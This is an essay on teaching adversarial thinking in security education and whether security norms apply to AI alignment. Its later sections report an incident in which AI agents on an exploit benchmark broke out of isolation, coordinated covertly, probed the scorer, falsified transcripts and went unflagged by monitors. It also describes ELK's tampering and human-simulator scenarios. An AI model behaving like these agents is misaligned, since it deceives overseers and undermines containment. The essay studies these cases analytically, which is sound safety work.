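Greg Conti and James Caroland, who taught for the American military, told their students that they would have to write down the first 100 digits of pi in an exam the next day. Hardly anyone can memorise that many digits overnight, so the students had to cheat, and any who were caught would fail. According to Craphound, the blog of the novelist Cory Doctorow, every student succeeded. One printed the digits on a false back cover for a Doctorow novel on the reading list.

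Other teachers have copied the exercise, since it needs only paper and someone to supervise. Temple University's *Pi Quiz due in class on Tuesday, September 4th* gave students about five minutes to write. They could cheat in groups, but if the teacher caught one member, the whole group would fail. This rule gave students a reason to consider how much each accomplice added to the risk.

Bowden, Chothia and colleagues, in *Teaching Adversarial Thinking by Having Students Circumvent Exam Rules*, describe a version at the University of Birmingham that rewards close reading. Third-year students received the exam rules two weeks in advance and had to get 60 digits of pi into the room without breaking them. The teachers had deliberately left gaps in the rules:

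- "Once seated", students had to stay in their seats, so anyone who never sat down could walk around. The invigilators told students to find a seat but were careful not to tell them to sit.
- Students couldn't talk to anyone else in the exam room except the invigilators, but they could talk to someone outside it.
- The rules banned devices that readily displayed stored digits of pi. One student brought a device that vibrated them instead.

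Someone flew a drone past the window carrying the digits on a sheet of paper, and someone else had the digits read out over the room's loudspeakers. The exam counted for only 2 per cent of the course mark. The teachers promised that nobody would face a misconduct charge, which was probably necessary, since several students had asked about this. The invigilators usually asked a student who broke a rule to stop, and let him try something else.

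In the Birmingham exam, students practice finding gaps between a rule's wording and its author's intent. Attackers exploit the same kind of gap when a security definition omits something important. In Conti and Caroland's version, students practice deceiving a watchful person, which is useful for a different kind of attack.

Bowden and colleagues report that their students liked the exam and understood its purpose, which is evidence of satisfaction and perhaps of motivation. An exam that everyone passes, like Conti and Caroland's, can't distinguish stronger students from weaker ones, and a single attempt can't show whether a student has improved. The students also knew that a solution existed and that they were supposed to look for it, which is rarely true of a designer at work.

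### Contests and games

In a capture-the-flag contest, players break into prepared systems to find hidden strings of text. Some contests also make each team defend its own system, but Bowden and colleagues cite earlier research in which students saw defending as an annoyance, and attack-only contests are now far more common. They also cite a US Air Force Academy study in which such a contest motivated students more than their regular assignments did. Schneier also recommends these contests, but says in the interview that he prefers open-ended challenges. A prepared puzzle has a flaw by design, however, so players get little practice at deciding that a system is sound or that a flaw doesn't matter.

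Build It, Break It, Fix It, a contest that researchers at the University of Maryland created, gives students practice at both building and attacking:

1. Each team writes a program to the same specification, for example a tamper-proof record of who has entered and left a building. Faster programs earn more points.
2. Teams receive each other's code and look for flaws. For each one they must submit a test that makes the program fail, so the organisers don't have to judge arguments about what might happen.
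3. The builders repair their programs. If one repair fixes several reported failures, the organisers count them as a single flaw.

In a 2016 paper, Andrew Ruef, Michael Hicks and colleagues analysed three contests with 116 teams and found that teams that had built successful programs were significantly better at finding security flaws in other teams' programs. Building a system may teach people where such systems fail, or able teams may be good at both. In a later study of 94 programs from the contest series, Daniel Votipka and colleagues found that 78 per cent had a vulnerability that came from misunderstanding a security concept, while 21 per cent had one that came from a simple mistake. This is some evidence that knowledge is not the easy part of security, since many builders knew that others would attack their programs but still didn't know how to protect them.

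Counting real flaws, as these contests do, is a better measure than a questionnaire or a list of imagined threats. But neither analysis was designed to show that taking part improves anyone, which would require comparing contestants with similar people who had spent the same time on something else.

At Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, students design the games themselves. *Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2018) describes a 12-week course that begins with lectures and practice attacks. Students then work in pairs to choose a vulnerability, invent a story around it, and prepare the virtual machines that other people will play on. Members of the university's security team test each game a week before an open day. The designers have to understand an attack well enough to divide it into steps that a stranger can follow.

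The evaluation in December 2017 covered 18 students and their ten games. Ten security staff tested the games, and nine of them thought the educational value was high, although the median rating for overall quality was only "good". On the open day, players gave 32 of 41 sessions one of the top two ratings for educational value. But nobody tested whether designing the games had made the students better at finding flaws. Six of the ten testers took longer than the designers had announced, by about 20 minutes on average, in games meant to take half an hour. This suggests the students still had trouble predicting how other people would approach a system.

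### Predicting an opponent

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, lets teachers state one part of adversarial thinking precisely. Suppose a defender can watch only one of two servers each night. Breaking into the first server when it is unwatched is worth 3 to an attacker, and breaking into the second is worth 1. A defender who considers only the value of the servers will always watch the first. The attacker soon notices and gains 1 every night by breaking into the second.

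If the defender instead watches the first server with probability p, the attacker can expect to gain 3(1 − p) by attacking the first and p by attacking the second. These are equal when

3(1 − p) = p, and so p = 3/4.

The attacker then gains only 3/4 a night on average, whichever server he chooses. To find this answer, the defender has to work out how the attacker will respond to the defence.

In *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking*, Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues tested students before and after two hours of basic game theory. The students became significantly better at anticipating others' strategic actions. The researchers suggest that such lessons may also make students more aware that they face human opponents, but they did not measure this. Hamman's textbook, *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, says that people can learn strategic thinking relatively easily and calls game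 theory a proven way to improve it.

The experiment supports a narrower claim about security, because a student who can predict an attacker's choice between two known targets may still fail to notice a third. A game theory problem normally lists the possible moves in advance, but in most of the attacks in earlier sections, the hard part was discovering that a move existed.

### Threat modelling in a classroom

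Structured threat modelling is a procedure for finding possible attacks. The best-known version is Microsoft's STRIDE. Students diagram how data moves through a system and mark where it passes between parts that are trusted to different degrees. They then check each component for six kinds of threat: impersonating someone, altering data, denying one's actions, revealing secrets, making the system unavailable, and gaining unauthorised privileges. Finally, they rank the threats and propose defences.

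Students examine one component at a time, so they may miss dangers that arise when sound components interact. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling*, tried to correct this in a software engineering course at Purdue University. In autumn 2023, the instructor added a lecture on viewing a system as a whole, including how its parts relate and how different attackers see it. The researchers then scored five team projects from that term and five from each of two earlier terms. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score for systems thinking was 1.65 in autumn 2021, 1.45 in spring 2023 and 2.55 after the new lecture.

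The lecture may have helped, but we can't tell from the scores because the assignment also changed. The new template included a question about whether any risk emerged from the interaction of several components. The score for recognising relationships rose from 1.40 in both earlier terms to 2.80, as we would expect if students had merely answered the new question. The new questions did not mention considering different perspectives, and the teams' score for that was 2.40, the same as in 2021. Students also had a new commercial tool that identified threats automatically, and there were only five teams in each group.

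The scoring guide measures how fully a team discusses threats, not whether the threats are real or the software has fewer flaws. All three groups did well on STRIDE itself, with average scores for threat analysis between 2.40 and 2.74. If ordinary instruction already produces nearly complete answers, having someone attack the software would be a better test.

### Threat modelling in New York City's government

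In the most ambitious field study, *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to staff at New York City Cyber Command in 2017. Cyber Command defends the computers of a government with about 300,000 employees. Twenty-five people, or 37 per cent of Cyber Command's staff, completed the study. None of them had used a threat modelling procedure before.

The training took two hours. In the first, an instructor explained a method adapted from military planning and applied it to the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars*, after which the class applied it to an imaginary online shop. In the second, each person worked through their own job:

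1. They stated their objective and listed everything they used to achieve it.
2. They chose the one asset on which all the others depended.
3. They listed what this asset had to do, what it needed in order to do so, and what could make each of those needs fail.
4. They considered who or what might cause each failure, including careless colleagues as well as attackers.
5. They wrote a plan to prevent it.

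Immediately after the training, 23 of the 25 participants said it was useful in their work, and 24 said so a month later. They proposed 147 defensive measures. By their own account, a third of these were new and almost another third improved on something the city already did. Two senior managers judged that 24 of the 25 plans would deal with the threats they described, but that only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. The managers rejected a fake plan that the researchers had slipped in, so they were evidently reading carefully.

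The city then acted on several of the proposals, and Stevens and colleagues examined its records for the next 120 days:

- Staff installed monitoring software on 1,331 machines that nobody had been watching. It detected 541 attempted intrusions, 59 of them critical.
- Eighty accounts began to require a second proof of identity besides a password. This stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special powers.
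- One analyst recommended paying outsiders to report flaws. In a 24-hour trial, 17 outside researchers found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server.

This is much better evidence than a satisfaction survey, because the city's systems became harder to attack, but it is weaker evidence that the staff had become better at finding flaws. Outsiders invited by the trainees found the three server vulnerabilities. Monitoring software and two-factor authentication are standard precautions that a consultant might have quickly suggested. Stevens and colleagues consider it important that an organisation which followed the official standards had still not adopted such measures, and they are probably right.

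The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much the method itself contributed. The city might have gained as much by giving each employee an uninterrupted hour to think about what could go wrong, then having managers act on the answers. The knowledge test gives this possibility some support. After a month, only 13 of 25 people could identify a "critical capability", a basic term of the method, from three options. Guessing would have produced about eight correct answers.

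The number of blocked attacks also has no baseline, because nobody had monitored those machines before. The lead engineer for the monitoring software believed that all 541 attempts could have succeeded or made systems unavailable, but this is one person's judgement about attacks that were blocked.

### Choosing people instead of training them

If training does little, an employer could try to recruit people who already have the mindset. In the study of 139 cybersecurity workers mentioned earlier, the traits that predicted managers' ratings had correlations of between 0.17 and 0.32. How much a correlation of 0.3 helps depends on how selective the employer can be. If scores follow a bell curve and the relationship is a straight line, then

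average gain in performance = correlation × average test score of those selected,

with both the gain and the scores in standard deviations from the mean of all applicants. The top tenth of applicants score about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so an employer who hires only them gains

0.3 × 1.75 ≈ 0.5 standard deviations.

An employer who has to accept half the applicants gains only about 0.24 standard deviations in average performance. A course that raised everyone's performance by half a standard deviation would help about as much as rejecting nine applicants in ten. Nobody has shown that a mindset course does this, but the comparison gives training a realistic target.

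Better tests could improve selection. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* evaluates a test that the Swedish armed forces developed for cyber defence recruits. About 100,000 young people completed a web form, 15,000 took general tests, 62 took the new test, 30 started training and 27 finished. The general ability test alone accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in course marks, and adding the new test raised this to 34 per cent. Both figures include a correction for having only excellent candidates left by that stage. They are very uncertain because they rest on 27 people, and course marks don't measure how many real flaws someone finds.

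An American test for similar recruits gives less reason to look for a special security trait. Its scores correlated with course grades at 0.64, compared with 0.73 for the armed forces' general test, and adding it to the general test improved the prediction by only 0.05.

The same article cites research on jobs of all kinds, which found that a sample of the work itself was the best single predictor of performance, with a correlation of 0.54. For security assessors, this would mean giving applicants an unfamiliar system and seeing what they find. Schneier similarly advises unknown cipher designers to make their name by breaking existing ciphers. An employer who uses a work sample doesn't need to know whether an applicant's skill came from talent or practice.

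The earlier finding that longer-serving military cybersecurity staff are more suspicious doesn't help an employer choose between selection and training, because less suspicious staff may have left. Greater suspicion also may not mean better judgement, because a person who suspects everything raises many false alarms.

### Whether the skill carries over

Students who learn to find flaws in a course's examples may not be able to find them in other systems. Psychologists call applying a skill in a new setting "transfer". In a 2002 review, Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci pointed out that researchers who disagreed about transfer were often describing different things. They proposed recording what people had learned and how far the new setting differed from the old one in subject, place, time, purpose, social situation and form. Transfer is called "near" when the settings are similar in these respects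 and "far" when they differ.

A student who learns to find flaws in one online shop and finds similar ones in another a week later shows near transfer. The same student shows far transfer if, a year later, they visit a relative and notice that anyone could collect a patient's medicine by giving a surname. Schneier describes professionals who can't enter a shop without noticing how to steal from it, a habit that also involves far transfer.

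Most of the evidence about teaching the mindset concerns near transfer. In New York, 20 of the 25 participants still used ideas from the training after a month, but in the same jobs they had applied them to during the training. At Brown, Young and Krishnamurthi looked for transfer between assignments on different subjects. Of the 138 answers they read after the first assignment, only six referred to earlier homework. They point out that students had been told to write briefly and may have used earlier ideas without mentioning them. Many more students tried unusual characters in the assignment on names than in the one on plagiarism, which may be a sign that they did, but the researchers don't claim that the earlier work caused the difference.

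Research on other kinds of training gives reason to doubt that skills learned in one area carry over to very different ones. A 2017 review by Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined many studies of whether chess lessons, music lessons and memory exercises improve children's general mental abilities or schoolwork. It found small to moderate benefits overall, but better-designed studies found smaller ones, and the benefits almost disappeared when the control group also did something new and interesting. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from enthusiasm and attention, which a lively course that teaches students to cheat on exams would also produce.

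General reasoning lessons have sometimes done better. Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett reported in 1986 that brief training in the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are more reliable than small ones, improved people's reasoning about everyday problems unlike the ones they had practised on. The training taught them a rule they could state and apply. Some security advice also takes this form, such as Yudkowsky's suggestion to write down every assumption that a system's safety depends on. Lessons that teach such rules may transfer further than practice at clever tricks, although the studies described here did not compare the two.

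### A trial that would settle the matter

A good trial would compare a mindset course with another course that is just as long and enjoyable, and would test students on systems that neither course had covered. It could run as follows:

1. Researchers recruit students at several universities, test them all, and assign them at random to a mindset course or to an equally long course on standard security techniques.
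2. After the courses, each student receives three unfamiliar systems, such as a parcel locker, a hospital's appointment procedure and a small program. Experts have planted flaws in each and added features that look dangerous but are safe.
3. The students first do a task that doesn't mention security, such as suggesting how to make the system easier to use. The researchers record which flaws they raise anyway.
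4. The researchers then ask the students to find flaws and explain how an attacker would exploit each one.
5. Judges who don't know which course a student took score the answers. An assistant first removes phrases that would reveal the course, because a student who had learned STRIDE would probably use its headings.
6. Each student also writes a small program, and outside experts count the flaws they can demonstrate in it.
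7. The students return six months later for another test with different systems.

Both groups should have the same software tools, including language models if the researchers allow them. The Purdue course let students use language models for threat modeling. When students have that help, a good list of threats may reflect the language model's ability more than their own.

The judges need to count false alarms because a course can increase the number of flaws students find just by making them more suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has ten real flaws and ten harmless features that look like flaws. Students from the ordinary course report five of the flaws and three of the harmless features, while those from the mindset course report eight and six. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from their willingness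 to say yes, gives the measure

d′ = z(share of real flaws reported) − z(share of harmless features reported),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For the ordinary course,

d′ = z(0.5) − z(0.3) ≈ 0.52,

and for the mindset course,

d′ = z(0.8) − z(0.6) ≈ 0.59.

The students from the mindset course found three more flaws, mostly because they reported more of everything. They were hardly any better at telling real flaws from harmless features, which is what d′ measures. Sometimes an organisation wants people to report more, because a missed flaw may do far more harm than a wasted hour. A team like curl's, which has more reports than it can check, would want people with a higher d′.

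The trial would have to be larger than most of the studies so far. A difference of 0.4 standard deviations would put about two-thirds of the mindset group above the average of the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researchers need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.4² ≈ 98 students in each group.

If one in five students doesn't return for the final test, the study should start with about 123 in each group, or nearly 250 in total. That is more students than took the introductory course at Brown, but several universities could run the study together.

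The researchers should publish their main measure in advance, so that they can't choose whichever result looks best. The retest of d′ on unfamiliar systems would be a sensible main measure. The unprompted task would help organisations decide how to use the training. If students improved only when someone asked them to look for flaws, the course could still produce better reviewers, but organisations would need to schedule reviews instead of relying on designers to notice problems by themselves. If students also raised more real flaws without being asked, and still did so six months later, that would be good evidence that a course can teach the habit Schneier described.

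## Whether security norms suit AI alignment

Nobody has run such a trial, so it is unclear whether people who learn to find flaws in a parcel locker can also find them in a program. Some AI researchers want to extend the security mindset much further, to alignment proposals, which are suggested methods for making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. A new proposal, like a new cipher, usually has no known flaw and little evidence that it is safe. Researchers disagree about whether to judge it like a cipher, partly because they have different parts of security in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky is thinking of the presumption of insecurity, while others are thinking of the bug hunter's proof of concept or the alarms that protect an office.

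### A search for plans that nobody foresaw

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need an AI that hates anyone. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an online article that sets the argument out, starts from what it means for a machine to optimise, or look for whatever scores highest on some objective U. A designer who predicts that the machine will choose plan x is claiming that

U(x) ≥ U(y) for every other plan y that the machine can find.

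If a prediction covers every y, one overlooked y can make it wrong. A cipher's designer similarly claims that every possible attack will fail, whereas a bridge builder only has to find one design that stands up.

AIXI, a mathematical design for a general intelligence that no real computer could run, picks whatever actions will maximise a number arriving on its reward channel. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, pictured people controlling that number and so training the machine to please them. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would score higher by taking control of the channel from them, an option Hutter had overlooked. Jürgen Schmidhuber made a similar oversight when he suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would turn to science and art. It would gain far more reward from a device that encrypts an endless row of zeros and then reveals the key,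 because data that had looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing.

The more plans a machine can compare, the more likely it is to find one its designer missed. Suppose one plan in a million scores higher than the intended plan and also does harm. A machine that compares ten random plans will find such a plan about once in 100,000 attempts. A machine that compares ten million will find at least one with probability 1 − e^-10, or about 99.995 per cent. Tests of the weaker machine would probably not have revealed the danger. The processor with one wrong multiplication was dangerous for the same reason.

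On this view, the absence of a known flaw is weak evidence of safety, and an alignment proposal needs an argument for its safety that outsiders can attack. Arbital's article recommends stating the argument mathematically where possible, partly because authors then can't reinterpret their claims when challenged. When Hay described what AIXI would do, anyone could check his description against AIXI's definition, and Hutter couldn't reply that he had meant something else. Rogaway's theorem about OCB2 was also exact, so others could try to refute it.

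Yudkowsky also thinks that nobody can add this kind of robustness at the end. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, his 2017 sequel to the dialogue about passwords, a security expert despairs of a company whose leader sees no danger in its trading drones. The expert puts the odds against the project at a million to one, so advice that improved them fivefold would still leave them at 200,000 to one. The same advice would raise a project with a 15 per cent chance to about 47 per cent. These odds are fictional, and the argument doesn't establish any real AI project's chance of success.

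### Training without an opponent

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5 per cent, replied in 2023 that Yudkowsky misunderstands what training does. AIXI pursues its reward by definition, whereas a modern AI system gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to improve its score. Pope thinks this almost never produces a network whose goal is a high score. He compares it to water, which settles at the lowest point it can reach but doesn't dig out lake beds to get lower. Likewise, a language model predicts text without trying to make text more predictable.

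Pope also sees no opponent in the training process. A defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the attacks that work. The training algorithm doesn't search for ways to defeat an alignment method, so a method that gives a system good values 99 per cent of the time will keep doing so. Pope accepts that users attack chatbots and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed. He aims to avoid creating one, and he thinks raising children is a better guide to that than computer security.

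A 99 per cent success rate is less reassuring the more often people use the method. If developers train 100 systems separately, the probability that at least one turns out badly is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Pope's comparison still holds, because each system's failure rate stays at 1 per cent instead of climbing. But that rate is tolerable only if people, or the other 99 systems, can contain the bad one.

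Readers replied that Pope had misdescribed the security mindset, which he treats as a claim that intuitions from computer security predict which alignment research will succeed. One reader thought his description sounded more like good programming practice, and recalled that Schneier's essay begins with ants sent by mail. Another wrote that the mindset is the habit of asking how a proposal breaks, and what happens if the AI thinks about the proposal. Pope answered that the laws governing training do not think about it. The two agreed that a misaligned AI would, but still disagreed about how many combinations of objective and training data would produce one.

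The readers are right about the definition, because asking how something could fail doesn't require an opponent. But their reply doesn't answer Pope's point about adaptation. Cryptographers presume that a new cipher is insecure largely because attackers keep learning, so a method that doesn't face such attackers deserves a weaker presumption against it.

### Lessons from twenty years of software failures

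In *Security Mindset* (June 2022), a practitioner writing as elspood drew lessons for AI from a career spent attacking and defending computer systems since 2000. For every new feature, elspood made programmers think of at least three ways to abuse it, such as a customer paying minus $100 to try to get a refund. Few programmers learned the mindset, but having one or two "champions" on a team greatly improved its chances of success. The most reliable predictor of how many flaws an organisation's software had was whether its leaders backed security with incentives. One employer, for example, threatened to fire anyone who closed a report without fixing the flaw.

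Every year, elspood found that attackers could put code into a web form on one client's site. After each test, the client added a filter against the string elspood had used. The fix was to encode whatever the site displayed, so that browsers would never run it as code. Elspood still thinks known failures are worth listing, because the industry needed many examples before it understood this fix. AI developers may not get many examples, since the first real failure could well be fatal, in elspood's view.

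The post also claims that assurance requires formal proofs, which the halting problem makes impossible. This is too strong, because the halting problem only rules out a single procedure that decides for every program whether it will stop. People can still prove things about a particular program, as the developers of seL4 did. In a later exchange under the heading *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, elspood agreed that such proofs could exist for software with many or even all of the desired security properties. For AI, the larger obstacle is that nobody can yet write down the property to prove.

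Elspood would also pay large rewards for information about reckless AI projects, and suggests that an unclaimed billion dollars would be some evidence that no such project exists. It would be better evidence than an unclaimed prize for breaking a cipher, because an insider would already know about the project and need no skill to discover it. But fear or loyalty could keep insiders quiet.

### Showing that an attack works

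An essayist who signs as lc drew a different lesson from security in March 2023. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* takes its name from a hackers' rule that a critic should produce a proof of concept (POC) or leave (GTFO). lc argues that people remember warnings that come true and forget those that don't, so critics gain by listing everything that could go wrong. But many plausible attacks fail because of small details, which the engineers who run large data centres choose with attackers in mind.

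lc illustrates this with an imaginary exchange about a real network program of the 1980s. A guest at a party warns the programmer that an over-long message could overwrite the program's instructions, and they agree to make the instructions read-only. This guards against an attack that doesn't normally work, and years later a different one takes down most of the internet. In a second version the programmer demands a working example, and the guest spends eight weeks building one. The guest discovers that the message can replace the address to which the program returns after finishing a task, and can point it at code inside the message itself. The two now know to stop the machine from running anything stored in that area.

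The demonstration doesn't protect them permanently, because lc supposes that somebody soon finds a way around the new defence. Changing the programming language so that such errors couldn't happen would have been a better fix. So lc's own example supports Yudkowsky's preference for removing an assumption over blocking an attack, while also showing that people reason badly about attacks they have never seen work.

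Some alignment failures are too dangerous to demonstrate. One reviewer of the essay wouldn't want even a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, and suggested that critics who lack a demonstration should admit that they're unsure. Security researchers don't always wait for a demonstration before preparing for an attack. A participant in a related discussion pointed out that cryptographers held a conference on post-quantum cryptography in 2006, when the proof of concept was a quantum computer that had factored 15. They had a mathematical argument that a larger machine would break RSA, and they knew that replacing RSA would take many years. Alignment critics seldom have an argument that strong, but the example shows that a strong argument can justify preparing for an attack that nobody can yet carry out.

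### Alarms as well as locks

Boaz Barak, who helped establish the limit on Merkle's puzzles, is a cryptographer who now works on AI. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), he borrows mostly from everyday computer security rather than asking for proofs. He doesn't expect any single insight to solve AI safety, and he wants several layers of defence, built early because good practice spreads slowly. For example, researchers knew in 1996 that the hash function MD5 had weaknesses, but many systems still used it in 2020.

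Barak wants AI systems to follow a detailed specification, to follow its spirit where it is unclear, and to keep doing so when an adversary supplies part of the input. He says nobody knows how to achieve this yet. He also considers detection more important than prevention. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95 per cent of attempts to get a dangerous answer. Someone who tries 100 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 per cent. If a monitor detects only 5 per cent of attempts, the same person has a 99.4 per cent chance of being caught. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent. An attacker who learned what the monitor misses could do much better, so Barak also wants monitors that withstand attack.

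His most disputed claim is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's present weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor state among stronger ones. This argument would answer the worry about Pope's one bad system in 100, but only if the other systems stay on the defenders' side, which they may not do if they share the same fault.

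### Is there an adversary?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in breaking into software. OpenAI had meant to keep most of the agents apart from each other and off the internet, but they found flaws in a shared internal service and used it to exchange messages and get online.

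OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had quickly worked out how to generate the answers. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

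Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Motive makes little difference to the company's defenders, because the agents could do a great deal regardless. Both Hugging Face and anyone relying on the test scores faced an adversary.

Pope's narrower claim, that training has no adversary, also holds in a sense, because the training algorithm did not plot anything. But OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the system's limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training then reinforced this behaviour, an overlooked option that had scored well, and OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the attack. Water never behaves like this, but Arbital's article would lead one to expect agents to be this inventive in pursuit of a better score.

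They were not simple maximisers either. Some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary of the investigation that others deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the group. This cooperation counts against Barak's idea of a balance of power, because hundreds of copies of one model were willing to work together against the rules.

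The incident provides much less evidence about alignment proposals. The exercise measured hacking ability under reduced safeguards and did not test any alignment method, so it can't show that a particular method would fail. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. The investigators looked only at those that did, and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, though they call these tools often unreliable. Greenblatt also reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Yudkowsky worries most about a system that would work against its designers for a long time and hide it, and this incident was not an example of that.

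### Can people see failures and repair them?

Elspood feared that the first real failure would leave nobody to learn from it, whereas Barak expects lessons from today's models to apply to stronger ones. The Hugging Face attack was a real failure that people did learn from. OpenAI calculates that its monitors, which read the reasoning that models write down as they work, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but they were not running on that evaluation. OpenAI also found that a model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get.

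OpenAI produced these figures itself, after the fact. During the investigation it tuned its monitors to the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred, so they may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of failure.

OpenAI's timeline is less encouraging. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, 60 days before the breach began, and an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In early July its security team responded to an outage by blocking a known route and rebuilding the service, which wiped the message board. By 8 July the service was running again, and that day an agent set up a new board by another method. Elspood's client with the yearly filters had made the same mistake of blocking an attack without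 removing its cause.

OpenAI has since isolated its systems more strictly and begun training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. The training addresses a likely cause, because 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine, among other things, whether the fixes made after such incidents address the root cause.

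Investigators also need records they can trust. The agents tried to alter their own transcripts to fool the scorer, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, they had made one command look like another. These attempts were small tests and easy to spot. Agents that altered transcripts more skilfully would weaken the case for learning from failures, because people can't fix failures they don't see.

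### Who has to prove what?

lc and Yudkowsky seem to put the burden of proof on opposite sides, but they are mostly talking about different claims. A participant in one discussion distinguished a critic who says that a program has a particular flaw from a developer who says that it has none. The critic should produce the flaw. The developer should produce an argument, and an outsider may doubt it without naming a flaw, because so many similar claims have turned out to be false.

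Another participant objected that AI has no comparable record. Firefox developers treat a crash that corrupts memory as a security flaw without waiting for an attack, because thousands of earlier attacks began with such crashes. Alignment researchers had no shared list of such warning signs in 2023. They now have a few well-documented cases, including this one, which justify more suspicion of agents that cheat on tests, but they still have far less evidence than cryptographers have about amateur ciphers.

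What a developer would have to show is also unsettled. Barak wants compliance to any required number of nines. To support a claim of 99.999 per cent by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about 300,000 random trials without a failure, since

0.99999^300,000 ≈ 0.05.

This may be feasible for an AI system, but it covers only situations like those in the test. An adversary, or the system's own search, may look for the remaining one case in 100,000.

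Developers have begun to accept part of the burden. In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. It decided to do this after a failure, and didn't specify in its account how much evidence would be enough. The earlier distinction between study and deployment helps here, but less than it does for ciphers, because studying a weak cipher harms nobody, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under study.

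### Do security intuitions transfer?

Pope thinks machine learning is as strange as quantum mechanics and that intuitions from other fields mislead people about it. As evidence, he cites Yudkowsky's assumption that generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, could not have worked at the first attempt, although their inventor says they did, within a day. One wrong guess is weak evidence, but it counts against trusting a general expectation that new methods will fail.

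Pope also argues, less convincingly, that the mindset can't be much use outside security because most people find it so unnatural. People find probability unnatural too, but it is useful almost everywhere.

Pope's best point is about how security experts earn their reputations. Schneier told newcomers to break ciphers, and Arbital's article likewise recommends asking self-described AI safety experts which proposals they have broken. In security, everyone can see when a system is broken, but a critic of an alignment proposal often has only an argument that it would fail in a future system. Pope thinks some of the failures Yudkowsky considers obvious would not happen in real systems. The article partly addresses this by asking for flaws in areas where a critic can demonstrate them decisively, but skill at finding those flaws may not carry over to other areas.

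The Hugging Face incident suggests that security intuitions carry over better to containing an AI system than to training one. A security professional would have recognised the shared service, the exposed passwords and the ignored warnings, and most of OpenAI's immediate repairs were standard security measures. The hundredfold drop with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software is harder to explain in security terms. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software. If the instructions caused much of the drop, the agents differed from human intruders, who would ignore such instructions.

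## How AI safety proposals are tested and screened

Many alignment proposals are meant for AI systems that nobody has built yet, so critics can't attack them the way cryptanalysts attack a cipher. Researchers have developed a way to look for flaws on paper instead. They also run experiments on today's models, where they often choose or plant a fault and see whether anyone can find or remove it.

### Builder and breaker

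The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, assesses proposals by playing a game with two roles. A builder proposes a way to train an AI system. A breaker then describes a badly behaved system that the training could still produce.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) demonstrates the game with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery. Its predictor takes a possible plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good. But some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce videos that look just as good. The predictor has to take the tampering into account to predict the video, so in some sense it knows about the tampering. The builder has to train a "reporter", an extra component that reads the predictor's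 internal state and honestly answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

The first round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes to train the reporter on situations so simple that people are sure what happened, and hopes that it will also be honest in harder ones.
2. The breaker picks a simple model of how the predictor and the people each reason about the world.
3. The builder describes the reporter he hopes to get, a "direct translator" that puts what the predictor knows into human terms.
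4. The breaker describes a different reporter that the same training could produce. This "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. If he can't, he has to propose something else.

The builder loses this round because the training can't tell the two reporters apart. Let h(x) be the answer people give in situation x, and t(x) the true answer. Training rewards a reporter for answering h(x). The human simulator always does so, while the direct translator answers t(x). In the training examples people are right, so

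h(x) = t(x),

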